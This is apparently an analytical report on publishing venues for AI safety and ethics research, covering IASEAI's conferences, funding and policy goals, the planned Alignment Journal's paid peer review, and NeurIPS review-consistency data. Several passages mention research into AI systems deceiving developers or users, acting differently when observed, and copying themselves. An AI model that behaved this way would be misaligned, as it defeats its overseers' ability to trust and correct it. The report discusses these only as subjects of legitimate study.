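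IASEAI's senior officers were still provisional more than a year after it became a non-profit. In January 2026, Russell was president "pro tempore" and Mark Nitzberg, also of Berkeley, was interim executive director, according to *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), Stellar Moments' unsigned summary of a webinar the association held that month. Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI* also lists a general manager and an interim associate director.

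CDAC puts the membership at more than 2,000 people. Stellar Moments counts 136 affiliated organisations "from over 100 countries". Most of those countries would then have only one affiliated organisation, so the country count may refer to individual members instead.

### Money from the Future of Life Institute, none from companies

The association's largest known funder is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is Max Tegmark. The institute recommended $1.85 million for general support in *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), which it published five days before the first conference. It recommended another $1.95 million on a page with the same title (2026).

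Stellar Moments reports that IASEAI refuses corporate gifts and relies entirely on volunteers. The claim about volunteers seems hard to reconcile with a grant of nearly $2 million, although the association could have spent the money on events and travel. The rule on gifts is stricter than FAR.AI's 10% limit on income from AI developers, but companies' employees still take part. Hugging Face and IBM have people on the Council, and staff of Google DeepMind and Microsoft gave keynotes in 2025.

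Refusing company money also doesn't make the association independent of its other donors. Tegmark gave a keynote on red lines for AI at the first conference, and red lines later became one of IASEAI's policy goals. But many scientists outside the institute also want red lines, so the overlap is weak evidence that the grants influenced the choice.

### The first conference, at the OECD

The association met for the first time at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 6–7 February 2025, shortly before the French government's AI Action Summit. Attendance was free. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, it was also by invitation only, and people first had to submit a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster. The OECD advertised a livestream, and CDAC's report of "thousands of participants" probably includes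 people who watched online.

ICT4Peace, a group that took part, describes ten keynote speakers. Five are known in this field mainly for warning about advanced AI or researching its safety: Russell, Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind. Four others spoke about subjects closer to ethics and social policy. Mitchell discussed how to develop ethical AI. Kate Crawford spoke about AI's harm to the environment, the journalist Maria Ressa about its effects on the media, and the economist Joseph Stiglitz about its economic risks. The tenth, Amandeep Singh Gill, was the United Nations envoy on technology.

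The organisers gave safety and ethics similar prominence on the main stage, but they seem to have divided the rest of the programme mostly by safety researchers' categories. The tracks that ICT4Peace names are global coordination, safety engineering, manipulation, alignment, interpretability and controlling real systems. Only manipulation obviously suits an ethics paper, though one could probably have fitted into global coordination.

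According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*, the conference had more than 40 talks. Hinton, who spoke remotely, urged scientists to agree on whether AI systems understand what they say. He compared the dispute to the one over climate change before scientists reached a consensus, and warned that without agreement people would misjudge what AI can do. On a strategy panel, Gillian Hadfield accepted that nobody yet knows which limits and standards to impose, but she wanted governments to build the capacity to act before they find out. SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) reports that Stiglitz questioned the assumption that markets alone would make AI serve society.

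A more technical talk, by Evi Micha, shows how the two fields can meet in one piece of mathematics. Developers commonly train language models by asking people to compare pairs of answers. From these comparisons they estimate a score r for each answer, and then train the model to produce answers with high scores. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

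e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The probability is one half if the scores are equal and about 73% if A scores one point higher. The formula places everyone's judgements on a single scale, so it treats people who disagree about values much like people who make random mistakes.

Micha instead treated the comparisons as votes. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, a reasonable voting rule should satisfy certain principles. For example, if every voter prefers A to B, the rule should not rank B above A. Micha showed that the Bradley-Terry-Luce model violates some basic principles and proposed other rules for learning the scores. An alignment researcher could use the result to train a model, and an ethicist could use it to argue about how developers should treat minorities.

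### The ten-point call to action

On the last day the association issued a ten-point call to action for lawmakers, academics and the public. The Schwartz Reisman Institute singles out three of the demands:

- recognising the significance of new developments in AI;
- preventing AI from disrupting institutions and society;
- increasing publicly funded research.

The first two demands are broad enough for a minister to accept without changing any law. Broad wording also suits an alliance of two communities, because a labour economist and an alignment theorist could both want to prevent disruption but have quite different events in mind. The demand for research money is more specific, and many of the people at the conference stood to benefit from it. By contrast, the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 had named particular kinds of AI system that governments should ban.

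The summit that followed gave little sign that governments had listened. The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), written by the advocacy group's attendee at the conference, notes that the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's pledges. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, said there that too much regulation could "strangle" AI development.

### What the association campaigns for

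IASEAI's policy goals had become more detailed by January 2026. Stellar Moments reports that the Council had received roughly 50 proposals across the four pillars and narrowed them down. In policy it chose:

- a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine;
- privacy for conversations with AI systems, including a bar on using them for training;
- limits on lethal autonomous weapons;
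- red lines, such as bans on systems that copy themselves, advise on biological weapons or impersonate people;
- protection for children against emotional dependence on AI.

This list mixes the two fields more thoroughly than the first conference's tracks did. McElhinney chairs the working group on the right to know, which matters to people whose access to aid or credit depends on an algorithm. Safety researchers commonly worry about self-replication, and a ban on impersonating people appeals to both groups.

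Russell wants developers to prove, before they release a system, that it will stay within the red lines. He compares this to inspecting a building before anyone moves in. The acceptable risk would depend on the harm. An AI system might be allowed to impersonate someone once a month, but for human extinction he suggests a limit of perhaps one chance in 100 million per year. Companies object that they don't know how to meet any numerical limit. Russell agrees that nobody can currently calculate the risk, because nobody understands how large language models work, but he thinks the problem is with the models, not the limit. He suggests that training a giant system nobody understands may be the wrong way to build AI.

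He also proposed two ways of enforcing such rules. Legal liability would make developers buy insurance, and insurers would then insist on safety measures, as they did when early electrical wiring caused fires. The other method relies on computer chips that check for a proof of safety before they run a program. These chips wouldn't need a central authority to approve each program, but no one yet knows how to write such a proof for a modern AI system.

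### The second conference, and its move to archival papers

The association met again on 24–26 February 2026, this time at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. Both numbers come from that article, which is full of praise for the event. "Researchers" is probably too narrow, since *IASEAI‘2026 Conference*, from the German AI research centre DFKI, also mentions guests from politics, civil society and industry. Bengio and Hinton spoke again. Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference* names the need for international red lines as a main theme.

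Authors could submit full papers to this meeting. In its template, IASEAI limited papers to ten pages, excluding references and optional appendices, and warned that it would not review longer ones. AAAI Press, which also publishes the proceedings of AAAI's alignment track, published the accepted papers. They are archival, since authors transferred their copyright and each paper received a DOI, a permanent identifier that other researchers can cite.

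AAAI Press left out all supplementary material and advised authors to post longer versions in an online repository. This would be a drawback for the forty-page proof about obedience under observation. Reviewers could read the full argument in an appendix, but the official version, unlike SaTML's, would contain only a summary.

The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference came out on 15 July, nearly five months after the meeting, and contain 58 items. They don't give the number of submissions, so the acceptance rate is unknown. Neither the template nor AAAI Press's instructions name the reviewers or give the review criteria. AAAI, by contrast, publishes the four questions its alignment reviewers must consider.

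The conference also had workshops with lighter selection. The organisers of AIMII, a workshop on manipulation and information integrity, asked for posters and lightning talks by 10 January and promised answers within a week. Researchers from DFKI helped run another workshop, on human oversight. They asked how oversight differs from other kinds of human involvement and what would make it effective under the EU AI Act.

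### A moral supervisor and a treaty

GRACE, one of the technical projects presented in 2026, is a design for keeping an autonomous AI agent within moral limits. Felix Jahn and colleagues, most of them at DFKI, separated what an agent may do from what would work best. A "moral module" applies logical rules to decide which actions are permissible in a given situation. It learns these rules from the feedback of a moral instructor, usually a person. A "decision module" wrapped around the agent then chooses the most effective of the permitted actions, and a "guardian" checks that the agent complies.

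The team illustrated the design with an AI therapy assistant, which might learn that encouraging dependence makes a patient return more often. A rule against encouraging dependence would remove that option before the agent compared the alternatives. People can read and dispute a logical rule, which they can't easily do with the numbers inside a neural network. But the system still depends on the quality of its instructor and of its description of the situation, so the rule won't help if the system fails to detect that a patient is becoming dependent.

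GRACE could count as either safety or ethics work. It uses containment, an idea from safety research, but the limits come from moral reasons and apply to ordinary products as well as dangerous ones. The design does not specify whose moral judgement the system should learn. At the webinar, Russell said that building one company's or country's values into the dominant AI systems would be cultural imperialism, whatever the values were.

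Aaron Scher and colleagues contributed a 16-page governance paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities. A reviewer can check whether the proposal's factual assumptions are right and whether countries could catch each other cheating. The judgement that the danger justifies stopping a technology many people want is much harder to review, because two competent reviewers could agree on every fact in the paper and still disagree about whether the agreement is justified.

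### How far the papers mix the two fields

The following table groups the 25 papers on pages 369 to 723 of the 2026 proceedings by subject, based on their titles. They appear there alphabetically by first author, from Li to Scher, so they should be a reasonable sample of the whole.

| Subject | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, privacy and effects on people or the environment | 9 | Bias in text and images; AI companies' environmental policies |
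| Governance, law and policy | 7 | Legal protection under the EU AI Act; a review of 775 data centres outside the United States |
| Technical safety and safety evaluation | 5 | Guardrails based on control theory; tests for stealth and situational awareness |
| Applied engineering and medicine | 3 | A simulator for self-driving cars; foot complications in diabetic patients |
| The relation between safety and ethics | 1 | *Mind the Gap!* by Roytburg and Miller |

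Ethics and social effects make up the largest group, a clear change from the tracks of the first conference, but neither community dominates. Established safety researchers also submitted work. Mary Phuong and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, who have both served on programme committees for FAR.AI's workshops, co-wrote the paper on stealth and situational awareness, which are abilities a model would need to deceive its developers.

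Most of the papers still belong fairly clearly to one field. A few combine them, such as one by Reese and colleagues on using language models to check how safely other models respond to users who show signs of psychosis. It uses evaluation, a method from safety research, to study risks to people who are vulnerable now. Pendse and colleagues do something similar with interpretability and mental health support. But authors can share a volume without reading each other's work, and the titles don't show whether the safety and ethics researchers in Paris attended the same sessions. A better test would be whether people who met there wrote papers together for the next conference.

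### Can a campaigning association judge research fairly?

Campaigning gives researchers at these conferences an audience that few scientific meetings have. The OECD's secretary-general was on the programme in 2025, and UNESCO provided the building in 2026. A researcher who has studied how further training weakens a model's safeguards, as Pandey and colleagues did, might meet an official drafting rules on the subject. The association is also seeking accreditation at the United Nations and a formal link with ISO, the international standards body. Both could help its members take part in negotiations, which individual academics can rarely do.

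The Center for AI Policy, which itself wanted stronger rules, was less sure about the reach of the first conference. Its representative wrote that the event "primarily convened those already committed to AI safety" and that the debate had to include people sceptical of regulation. This criticism suggests that a policy campaign can narrow a meeting's audience as well as widen it, because people who dislike the campaign have less reason to come.

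Apart from who attends, there is the question of whether the association can judge research when it has an interest in what some of that research finds. Russell argued at the webinar that IASEAI's position is much closer to most people's views than the technology companies' position is. The 2026 proceedings include a survey by Sargent and colleagues of the American public's attitudes to different ways of governing AI. If such a survey found that most people were happy with light regulation, publishing it would be embarrassing for the campaign. Nothing suggests that this influenced the reviewers, but outsiders don't know who the reviewers were.

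The American Medical Association is a good precedent for combining the two jobs, since it lobbies politicians and also publishes *JAMA*, a leading medical journal. Russell compared its ban on doctors taking part in executions to a possible rule on autonomous weapons that would bind IASEAI's members. Readers can trust a journal like *JAMA* if its editors decide what to publish without asking the lobbyists. IASEAI has separate pillars for research and policy, but its Council guides both, and it is not clear whether anyone who works on the policy goals also helps to choose the papers.

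Other venues have interests too. For example, employees of AI companies help choose the speakers at FAR.AI's workshops. IASEAI is at least open about its aims, so a sceptical reader knows which results to examine more carefully.

The accepted papers give some reassurance that reviewers did not favour mathematical proofs over experiments on existing models. They might have done so if they shared Russell's doubt that today's methods can ever provide the necessary guarantees, and CDAC describes "provably safe" AI as one of the association's research aims. Only two of the 25 titles clearly indicate a formal guarantee, one about reinforcement learning and the other about privacy. Several papers, including the one on diabetes, have no bearing on the campaign.

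None of the 25 titles indicates an argument against regulation. The reviewers may have rejected such papers, or their authors may not have thought to submit them to an association that campaigns for binding rules. The number and subjects of the rejected papers would help distinguish these explanations.

Advocacy may distort how people understand the association's policy statements more than it distorts how its reviewers treat papers. Researchers needed to submit only an abstract to propose a talk at the 2025 conference. The Schwartz Reisman Institute wrote that that year's call to action derived from the research presented at the conference and the discussions there, so a politician could easily conclude that experts had checked the evidence behind all ten points in the call.

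## The case for a separate journal: ILIAD and the Alignment Journal

IASEAI accepts papers on subjects ranging from biased images to a treaty on superintelligence. ILIAD, a conference for theorists, and the Alignment Journal, which grew out of its proceedings, are much narrower in scope. Their organisers mainly want mathematical and conceptual work on alignment, including work that would still apply to AI systems nobody has built yet.

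### The argument that theory has no good home

Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, accept that far more safety research now appears at machine learning conferences and inside AI companies than in the field's early years. They think most of it concerns near-term problems that researchers can study by experiment, and that this focus is partly justified because there are now capable models to test. They complain that abstract and long-term research still lacks suitable academic journals and conferences. Much of it stays on forums, on social media or in private conversations, where authors have no good way to attract the best criticism.

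They also describe mutual contempt between academics and alignment researchers. Some academics find alignment researchers sloppy, ignorant of earlier literature and prone to hubris, while some alignment researchers find academics slow, incremental, obsessed with credentials and reluctant to criticise misleading papers in public. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel see a good deal of truth in both views, and they wanted a venue to combine the two groups' strengths. They also looked to game theory and cybernetics as precedents, believing that a first conference followed by a journal helped both fields grow.

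In *An Alignment Journal*, the journal's planners go through the existing venues and find fault with each:

- Traditional journals are slow, expensive and conservative, and the people who run them often don't know the alignment literature or the problems behind it.
- Machine learning conferences favour short-term capabilities, and they often have no place for research outside conventional computer science.
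- Workshops are poor at filtering for quality, cost a lot to attend and don't give authors a formal publication. People who explain AI risks to the public also prefer to cite peer-reviewed research.
- Forums publish instantly, but universities regard criticism there as informal, so experts get little credit for the time they spend on it.

The complaint about conferences is the easiest to dispute, because AAAI's alignment track has accepted this kind of theory. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a co-chair of that track, is a senior editor of the new journal, so he presumably thinks there is room for both. The planners have a stronger case about paper length and checking proofs. AAAI's alignment papers are short, and a reviewer with a batch of them and a fixed deadline is unlikely to work through a long proof.

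### Why they chose a journal

Conferences matter more than journals in machine learning, and the planners say they work well because people meet in person, authors who submit papers can also serve as reviewers, and deadlines make everybody work faster. The planners still chose a journal, mainly to publish each paper as soon as it is ready. If a subject had only one conference a year, authors who missed the deadline would have to wait until the next year, whereas in a subject with several they could submit to another one sooner.

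The planners also want many reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, who would not be among the submitting authors. They think that deadlines encourage sloppy reviews and that payments and periodic awards could provide the same motivation. Organising a meeting also takes a lot of work that doesn't improve peer review. The planners lose little by not holding one, since their sister project ILIAD already runs a conference for much the same people.

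The founders of the Alignment Forum chose a forum over a journal in 2018. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel agree that a forum is faster, and add that it attracts the people most interested in a post, while an editor has to guess who they are. But an editor can get somebody to read a neglected paper carefully and make its author compare it with earlier work. They describe researchers' time as the scarce resource and judge each feature of a venue by whether it saves or wastes that time.

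### Two trial runs

About 120 people attended the first ILIAD, from 28 August to 3 September 2024, at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. The organisers randomly assigned each submitting author two other papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The nine workshop papers came out more than eight months after the meeting. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel called this delay "silly" and set themselves a two-month limit for the next issue.

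They also admitted that they had no experience of running peer review, that the work was a heavy burden on people with other priorities, and that they had struggled to apply a consistent standard. Their main worry had been getting too few submissions, but they received enough. They thought the overall quality was good, though random reviewing gives little independent support for that judgement.

The second meeting, ODYSSEY, was at the same venue on 25–29 August 2025. ILIAD advertised it as a five-day unconference for more than 100 people, with free tickets and help with travel for those who needed it. The topics included agent foundations (the study of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals), singular learning theory (a mathematical approach to how neural networks learn) and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a question too hard to answer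 alone. The organisers planned to invite researchers whose papers had been provisionally accepted to give featured talks.

For the non-archival ODYSSEY proceedings, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel planned to post submitted papers publicly and let anyone send the editor an unsolicited review. In the comments below the post, Riedel said the editors would ask whether a topic was worth studying and whether another venue could review it substantially better. The second question ruled out almost all work on interpretability, which existing journals already accept. If no other venue would review a worthwhile paper, they preferred an imperfect review to none.

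The organisers offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. They offered another $100 for a reviewer abstract, a short public assessment of an accepted paper, written by one of its reviewers for prospective readers. They budgeted about $850 a paper, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each plus the abstract.

The trial revealed little about the effect of paying reviewers. When the planners described it in *An Alignment Journal* in April 2026, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme. The first reports had arrived promptly, but the planners recognised that the conference deadline might have been the reason. Reviewers were slow to answer authors after the conference, and the planners wondered whether to tie payment to the whole exchange.

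### What a reviewer abstract adds

A journal that publishes only its decision to accept a paper loses most of what its reviewers learned. Publishing the whole discussion would preserve it, but would make the discussion somewhat less candid and make readers follow arguments that the two sides later settled. The reviewer abstract is meant to give readers the useful part of the discussion in 150 to 500 words. The ODYSSEY organisers told reviewers to avoid an overall verdict and to describe a paper's deficiencies instead of calling it weak.

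One of the ODYSSEY papers, by Abram Demski, is about updateless decision theory. Roughly, an agent that follows this theory acts on the plan it would have chosen before it observed anything. Demski looks for conditions under which such an agent would never prefer to change how it makes decisions. In his abstract, he criticises earlier proofs for relying on strong assumptions. Daniel Alexander Herrmann, who signed the reviewer abstract, points out that Demski's theorems do too. Herrmann also warns that readers hoping for new mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic", because the main contribution is to clarify what makes a decision problem fair.

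Another paper, by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, deals with very wide neural networks whose weights are still random. They prove that the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent exactly when the network's activation function σ, which turns each artificial neuron's input into its output, is nonlinear and satisfies

E[σ(z)] = 0,

where z is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The function tanh meets the condition because its positive and negative values cancel out. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has an average of about 0.4, so it works only if one subtracts that amount. Dunbar and Aaronson want to use such networks to study the limits of interpretability. In the reviewer abstract, an anonymous reviewer describes the result as useful but a fairly straightforward extension of known ones, a point missing from the authors' own abstract.

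Both assessments would help someone decide whether to read the paper. But they are among three that the planners selected to promote the idea, so others may be less informative. The organisers had worried that authors and reviewers would argue over the wording, but saw very little conflict. That could mean the reviewers were fair, or that they toned down their criticism to avoid a dispute.

Authors will have a strong bargaining position over the reviewer abstract, since they can withdraw an accepted paper if they can't agree to it. The planners would regret a withdrawal so late in the process and expect the editor to look for a compromise. They considered having editors write the abstracts, since editors might be more neutral, but decided that reviewers know the papers better.

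### From preprint to published article

Authors must first post their paper under their own names on a recognised preprint server, such as arXiv or PhilPapers. The journal therefore does not attempt double-blind review, which the planners consider hopeless now that reviewers can also ask a language model to guess who wrote a paper.

The editors desk-reject papers that clearly fail the journal's criteria. The Alignment Journal's plans for using AI include software that would point out significant errors for an editor to check at this stage. If the software proves accurate, the journal might later return papers with flagged errors automatically and let authors resubmit after considering the criticism. The journal acknowledges that this would shift work onto authors, so it wants to be sure that the errors are real.

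A senior editor usually recruits an action editor to run the review, much as an area chair does at a conference. The journal shows the paper on its homepage, where researchers can nominate themselves as reviewers. Editors judge these volunteers' expertise as they would anyone else's. They typically invite at most one reviewer suggested by the authors. They also search for candidates with a language model, which may find suitable people in other fields whom the editors have never met.

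Volunteers are more likely to care about a paper than the randomly chosen reviewers of the first ILIAD, but they may include the authors' friends and rivals, who could be biased. The planners say this bias is probably smaller than that of reviewers whom authors propose. If a paper on the public list never appears in the journal, people can also infer that the editors rejected it or the authors withdrew it. This may deter some authors, although the planners say feedback on the idea has been more positive than negative.

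Under the April proposal, authors don't know who their reviewers are during the review, and the discussion is confidential. Reviewers may ask authors for clarification before writing a full report, which could keep them from basing a long criticism on a misunderstanding. Authors and reviewers may use language models freely but remain responsible for what they submit. The journal may also supply a report from a specialised AI service, costing about $30. Reviewers would see it only after submitting their own reports, so that they don't all start from the same opinion.

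If the editors accept the paper, the journal publishes it with the reviewer abstract and, by default, the reviewers' names. Articles are free to read and free to publish. If the editors reject the paper, the reviewers stay anonymous, but the authors may publish the discussion if they think the review was unfair. The planners concede that a reviewer could still get a good paper rejected and remain anonymous.

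Riedel hopes to eventually cut the time from submission to publication to about a month. The draft payment scheme allows four weeks for the first report alone, so the journal could meet this target only if reviewers finished early and authors needed to change very little.

Unlike the ODYSSEY proceedings, the journal is archival. The planners knew this might deter authors who did not want to risk their only publication of a result on an untested journal, but they thought an archival journal would earn more respect. The editors will consider a substantially extended version of a conference paper, but merely restoring proofs left out of the conference version is not enough.

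Under this rule, if a short version of the forty-page proof about obedience under observation appeared at NeurIPS, the same theorem with the full proof could not then go to the journal. The submission would need something more, such as a new theorem. Otherwise, the researchers would have to choose between NeurIPS's large audience and the journal's thorough check.

### What a review would pay

In April 2026 the planners expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review and an average of about $3,000 for each paper, three and a half times the figure for ODYSSEY. They offered this formula as one possible starting point:

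payment = q × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + $300 for the reviewer abstract.

Appendices don't count towards the page total. The multiplier q is 1 for a standard review and 2 for an excellent one, and "weeks early" means weeks before the four-week deadline. The table shows two worked examples for a 20-page paper.

| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with the abstract |
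|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $500 | $500 |
| After the quality multiplier | $500 | $1,000 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | None | $300 |
| **Total** | **$600** | **$1,500** |

The planners argue that $3,000 is reasonable because, by their estimate, a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. Payment might also persuade experts who doubt the new journal that reviewing for it is worth their time. It could let some researchers spend up to about a quarter of their working hours reviewing, though the planners don't want anyone to do it full-time.

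The rule on appendices could discourage the careful checking the planners want. A reviewer of the forty-page proof would earn $900 for a standard review delivered on the deadline. Moving thirty of those pages to an appendix would reduce the payment to $300 for the same amount of mathematics. The planners say they might handle long appendices with guidelines on a paper's "effective" length.

They raise most of the other objections to paid review themselves. Money may displace the goodwill that leads people to review for free, as some studies of blood donation suggest. Reviewers may resent having an editor judge their work, with $500 at stake on a 20-page paper, or suspect that they would earn more for a favourable report. Editors might reward their friends. Other academics might see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money.

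Some people can't accept payment, including many government researchers and foreign students on education visas in the United States. The planners would let them direct the money to a charity, but admit this is a much weaker incentive. They treat the payment scheme as an experiment, to be changed or dropped if it has bad effects.

### What the journal wants, and what it refuses

The Alignment Journal aims to address the challenges of designing a superintelligent AI that shares human values. It asks for claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Such a claim could be a theorem, a proven guarantee about a safety method, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Experiments are welcome if they test or support such a claim.

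Suppose researchers find that one chatbot deceives its users in 12% of tests. That number alone would not meet the journal's standard, because it would lose most of its interest once the company withdrew the chatbot. A proof that a common training method gives any system a reason to deceive would meet the standard, and the researchers could use the 12% figure to illustrate it. The editors would also like more negative results, including counterexamples to published guarantees and failed attempts at a formal theory where the author can explain the failure.

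Editors judge papers mainly by three criteria:

- **Correctness.** Proofs must be right and arguments sound. Authors must also give caveats the prominence they deserve, in the abstract if necessary.
- **Insight.** The paper must improve the principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score does not normally show insight, but a good synthesis of known results can.
- **Value.** At least some alignment researchers should have nothing more valuable to read at the moment.

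The third criterion is unusual because it could favor a theorem that matters a great deal to thirty specialists over a sound paper that mildly interests thousands. But editors will have to guess what their readers need most, and that guess is harder to check than a proof.

The editors reject papers that fail these criteria without sending them to reviewers. Their examples are:

- interpretability findings with no formal claim about what such findings can establish;
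- tests of what models can do or tend to do, unless they come with a theoretical or conceptual advance;
- benchmark and dataset papers;
- training methods that lack a principled basis and that the authors judge mainly by performance;
- attacks and defences that do not engage with theory;
- research agendas and position papers without a strong technical or conceptual contribution;
- surveys without deep synthesis.

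Many papers in AAAI's alignment track and most at SaTML would probably fall into one of these groups. For now, the journal is also unlikely to review work on human-AI interaction, ethics, governance or security engineering, which make up much of what IASEAI publishes. The forty-page proof suits the journal well because its theorem does not depend on any particular model.

When a reader of the first announcement asked about replications, a team member replied that the journal did not yet plan to publish replications of empirical work, because the team wanted to start with a narrow, theoretical scope. The editors do welcome refutations of published results, so a researcher who repeated an experiment and got a different answer might be able to publish there, but one who confirmed the original finding would have to publish elsewhere. The new journal will therefore do little about the lack of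 replications that Navaie noticed.

### Editors, advisers and funders

Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions and, for now, settle policy by consensus. They include Hadfield-Menell; Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for safe agents; and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who leads research at the organisation Timaeus. Tim Rudner of the University of Toronto, Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist at University College London, and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind are also senior editors. The managing editors, Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run the journal's operations.

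Seven advisers can see the whole editorial process but do not normally handle papers. An adviser can also act as an ombudsman for complaints against the senior and managing editors. The advisers include Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems on human feedback, Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon, and Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Another, Jacob Tsimerman, won a Fields Medal in 2026 and is a mathematics professor at Toronto and a safety researcher at OpenAI. The first announcement in *An Alignment Journal* also named Aaronson, Marcus Hutter and Victoria Krakovna, the last two from Google DeepMind.

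The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of FAR.AI's supporters, has added money, and NTT Research, where Riedel works, contributes in kind. The journal has not given the amounts. It legally belongs to Principles of Intelligence, the non-profit that also houses ILIAD, and expects to become independent later.

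### Objections to the name, the scope and the backers

One reader of the first announcement objected that "alignment" means the specific task of making an AI's values match human ones, whereas the journal seemed to cover theoretical AI safety in general. The reader, for example, studied which kinds of AI system would be harmless even without human values. The planners do not seem to have answered directly, but they had already called the label broad and contested and left later changes of scope to the editorial board. In its scope statement, the board keeps the narrow aim but also invites work on understanding, predicting and steering AI systems, so research like the reader's would probably fit, though the name may still put off some people who do it.

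Another reader, who considered most key questions in alignment philosophical, asked whether the journal would accept speculative philosophy that was not yet fully worked out. Riedel replied that the journal could review a field well only if it had a good editor for it. Riedel also thought it risky for a new technical journal to publish work judged by less objective standards, because seeming even slightly soft could damage its reputation. But Riedel saw no point in founding a journal that excluded the work that mattered, and invited the reader to collect examples of philosophy papers it ought to publish.

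The scope statement now lists decision theory and moral philosophy, including metaethics, among the subjects the journal especially welcomes. But the requirement that an argument be precise enough to be wrong still excludes the exploratory philosophy the reader had in mind. If the reader is right about which questions are important, some of the most important early work will stay on forums.

A third criticism was that the announcement seemed written for LessWrong, the forum where the planners posted it, and not for academics in general. The critic listed phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" and "credibly status-accruing". Riedel answered that the team tended to talk this way and promised more conventional language. The complaint matters because the journal needs reviewers from other disciplines, who may judge from the vocabulary whether the invitation is meant for them.

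Readers also asked what would happen if AI companies offered money, hoping to make tests of their models' abilities more prestigious to publish. Riedel thought the risk of bias, and of looking biased, outweighed the benefit. With such funding, the journal would have to disclose it on every paper by the company's employees and keep its editors and reviewers free of conflicts. Riedel was more open to donations from individual employees, and hoped for a broad range of donors like arXiv's. The editors have since decided to reject tests of models' abilities unless they bring a theoretical or conceptual advance, which removes the temptation readers had asked about.

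The journal's links to companies are mostly through the people who run or advise it. Van Roy has a say in every policy decision and leads a team at Google DeepMind, and three of the advisers named above work there or at OpenAI. In April the planners still listed their conflict-of-interest policy as undecided. It will also need to cover links within the field. Aaronson, for instance, advises the journal and co-wrote one of the three papers that the planners used to advertise reviewer abstracts.

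### Progress by October 2026

In early 2026 Riedel expected the first submissions in April at the earliest. The journal has since begun inviting submissions of selected papers, and other authors can email to ask for an invitation. It planned to let anyone submit "sometime in October". By 7 October it had not announced that submissions were open to everyone, and it does not appear to have published any articles.

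The planners have promised to publish figures on turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction. They acknowledge that the journal could become a bottleneck for people chasing status or waste researchers' time. They say they will continue only if the community's feedback is positive and the editors still think the journal does some good. If it closes, the accepted papers will stay online.

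## Do specialist reviewers judge safety work better?

Supporters of specialist review expect reviewers who know the literature to be better at finding gaps in arguments, while critics worry that specialists share the field's assumptions. For example, a specialist may check a paper's proof but accept its assumption that a capable system will try to deceive its trainers. A sceptic from another field would question that assumption first.

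The two sides don't always mean the same thing by "specialist". A reviewer of the forty-page proof about obedience under observation might know the mathematics but never have thought about AI safety, or might know the research on deceptive systems but be unable to check the proof. A specialist venue doesn't guarantee either kind of expertise. ILIAD, for example, assigned its first papers to reviewers at random.

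### Agreement, errors and later value

"Better" reviewing can mean that reviewers agree with each other more often, that they catch more errors, or that they choose papers that later prove valuable. Reviewers can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, imagine two committees that accept whichever papers have the most references. The committees would agree with each other but still choose badly.

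Cortes and Lawrence also argue that some disagreement is useful. Every committee makes mistakes, and if all committees made the same ones, some kinds of paper would never get in anywhere. This is a reason to want several venues for safety research. A paper that NeurIPS rejects has a real second chance only if the next reviewers think differently.

### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014, the NeurIPS programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, and theirs appears to be the latest of its kind at a main AI conference. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the results of the two experiments.

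| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but each rejected about half of what the other accepted. The 2021 total includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, and it counts those papers as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on about 27% of papers.

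The figure for chance depends on how many papers a venue accepts. If two committees each accept a share *a* of the papers at random, they will disagree on

2a(1 − a)

of them. NeurIPS committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers in 2021, which gives 35.1%. A small safety venue that accepted half its submissions would have a chance rate of 50%, so its committees could disagree more often than those at NeurIPS and still be more reliable. Anyone comparing the two kinds of venue would have to allow for this.

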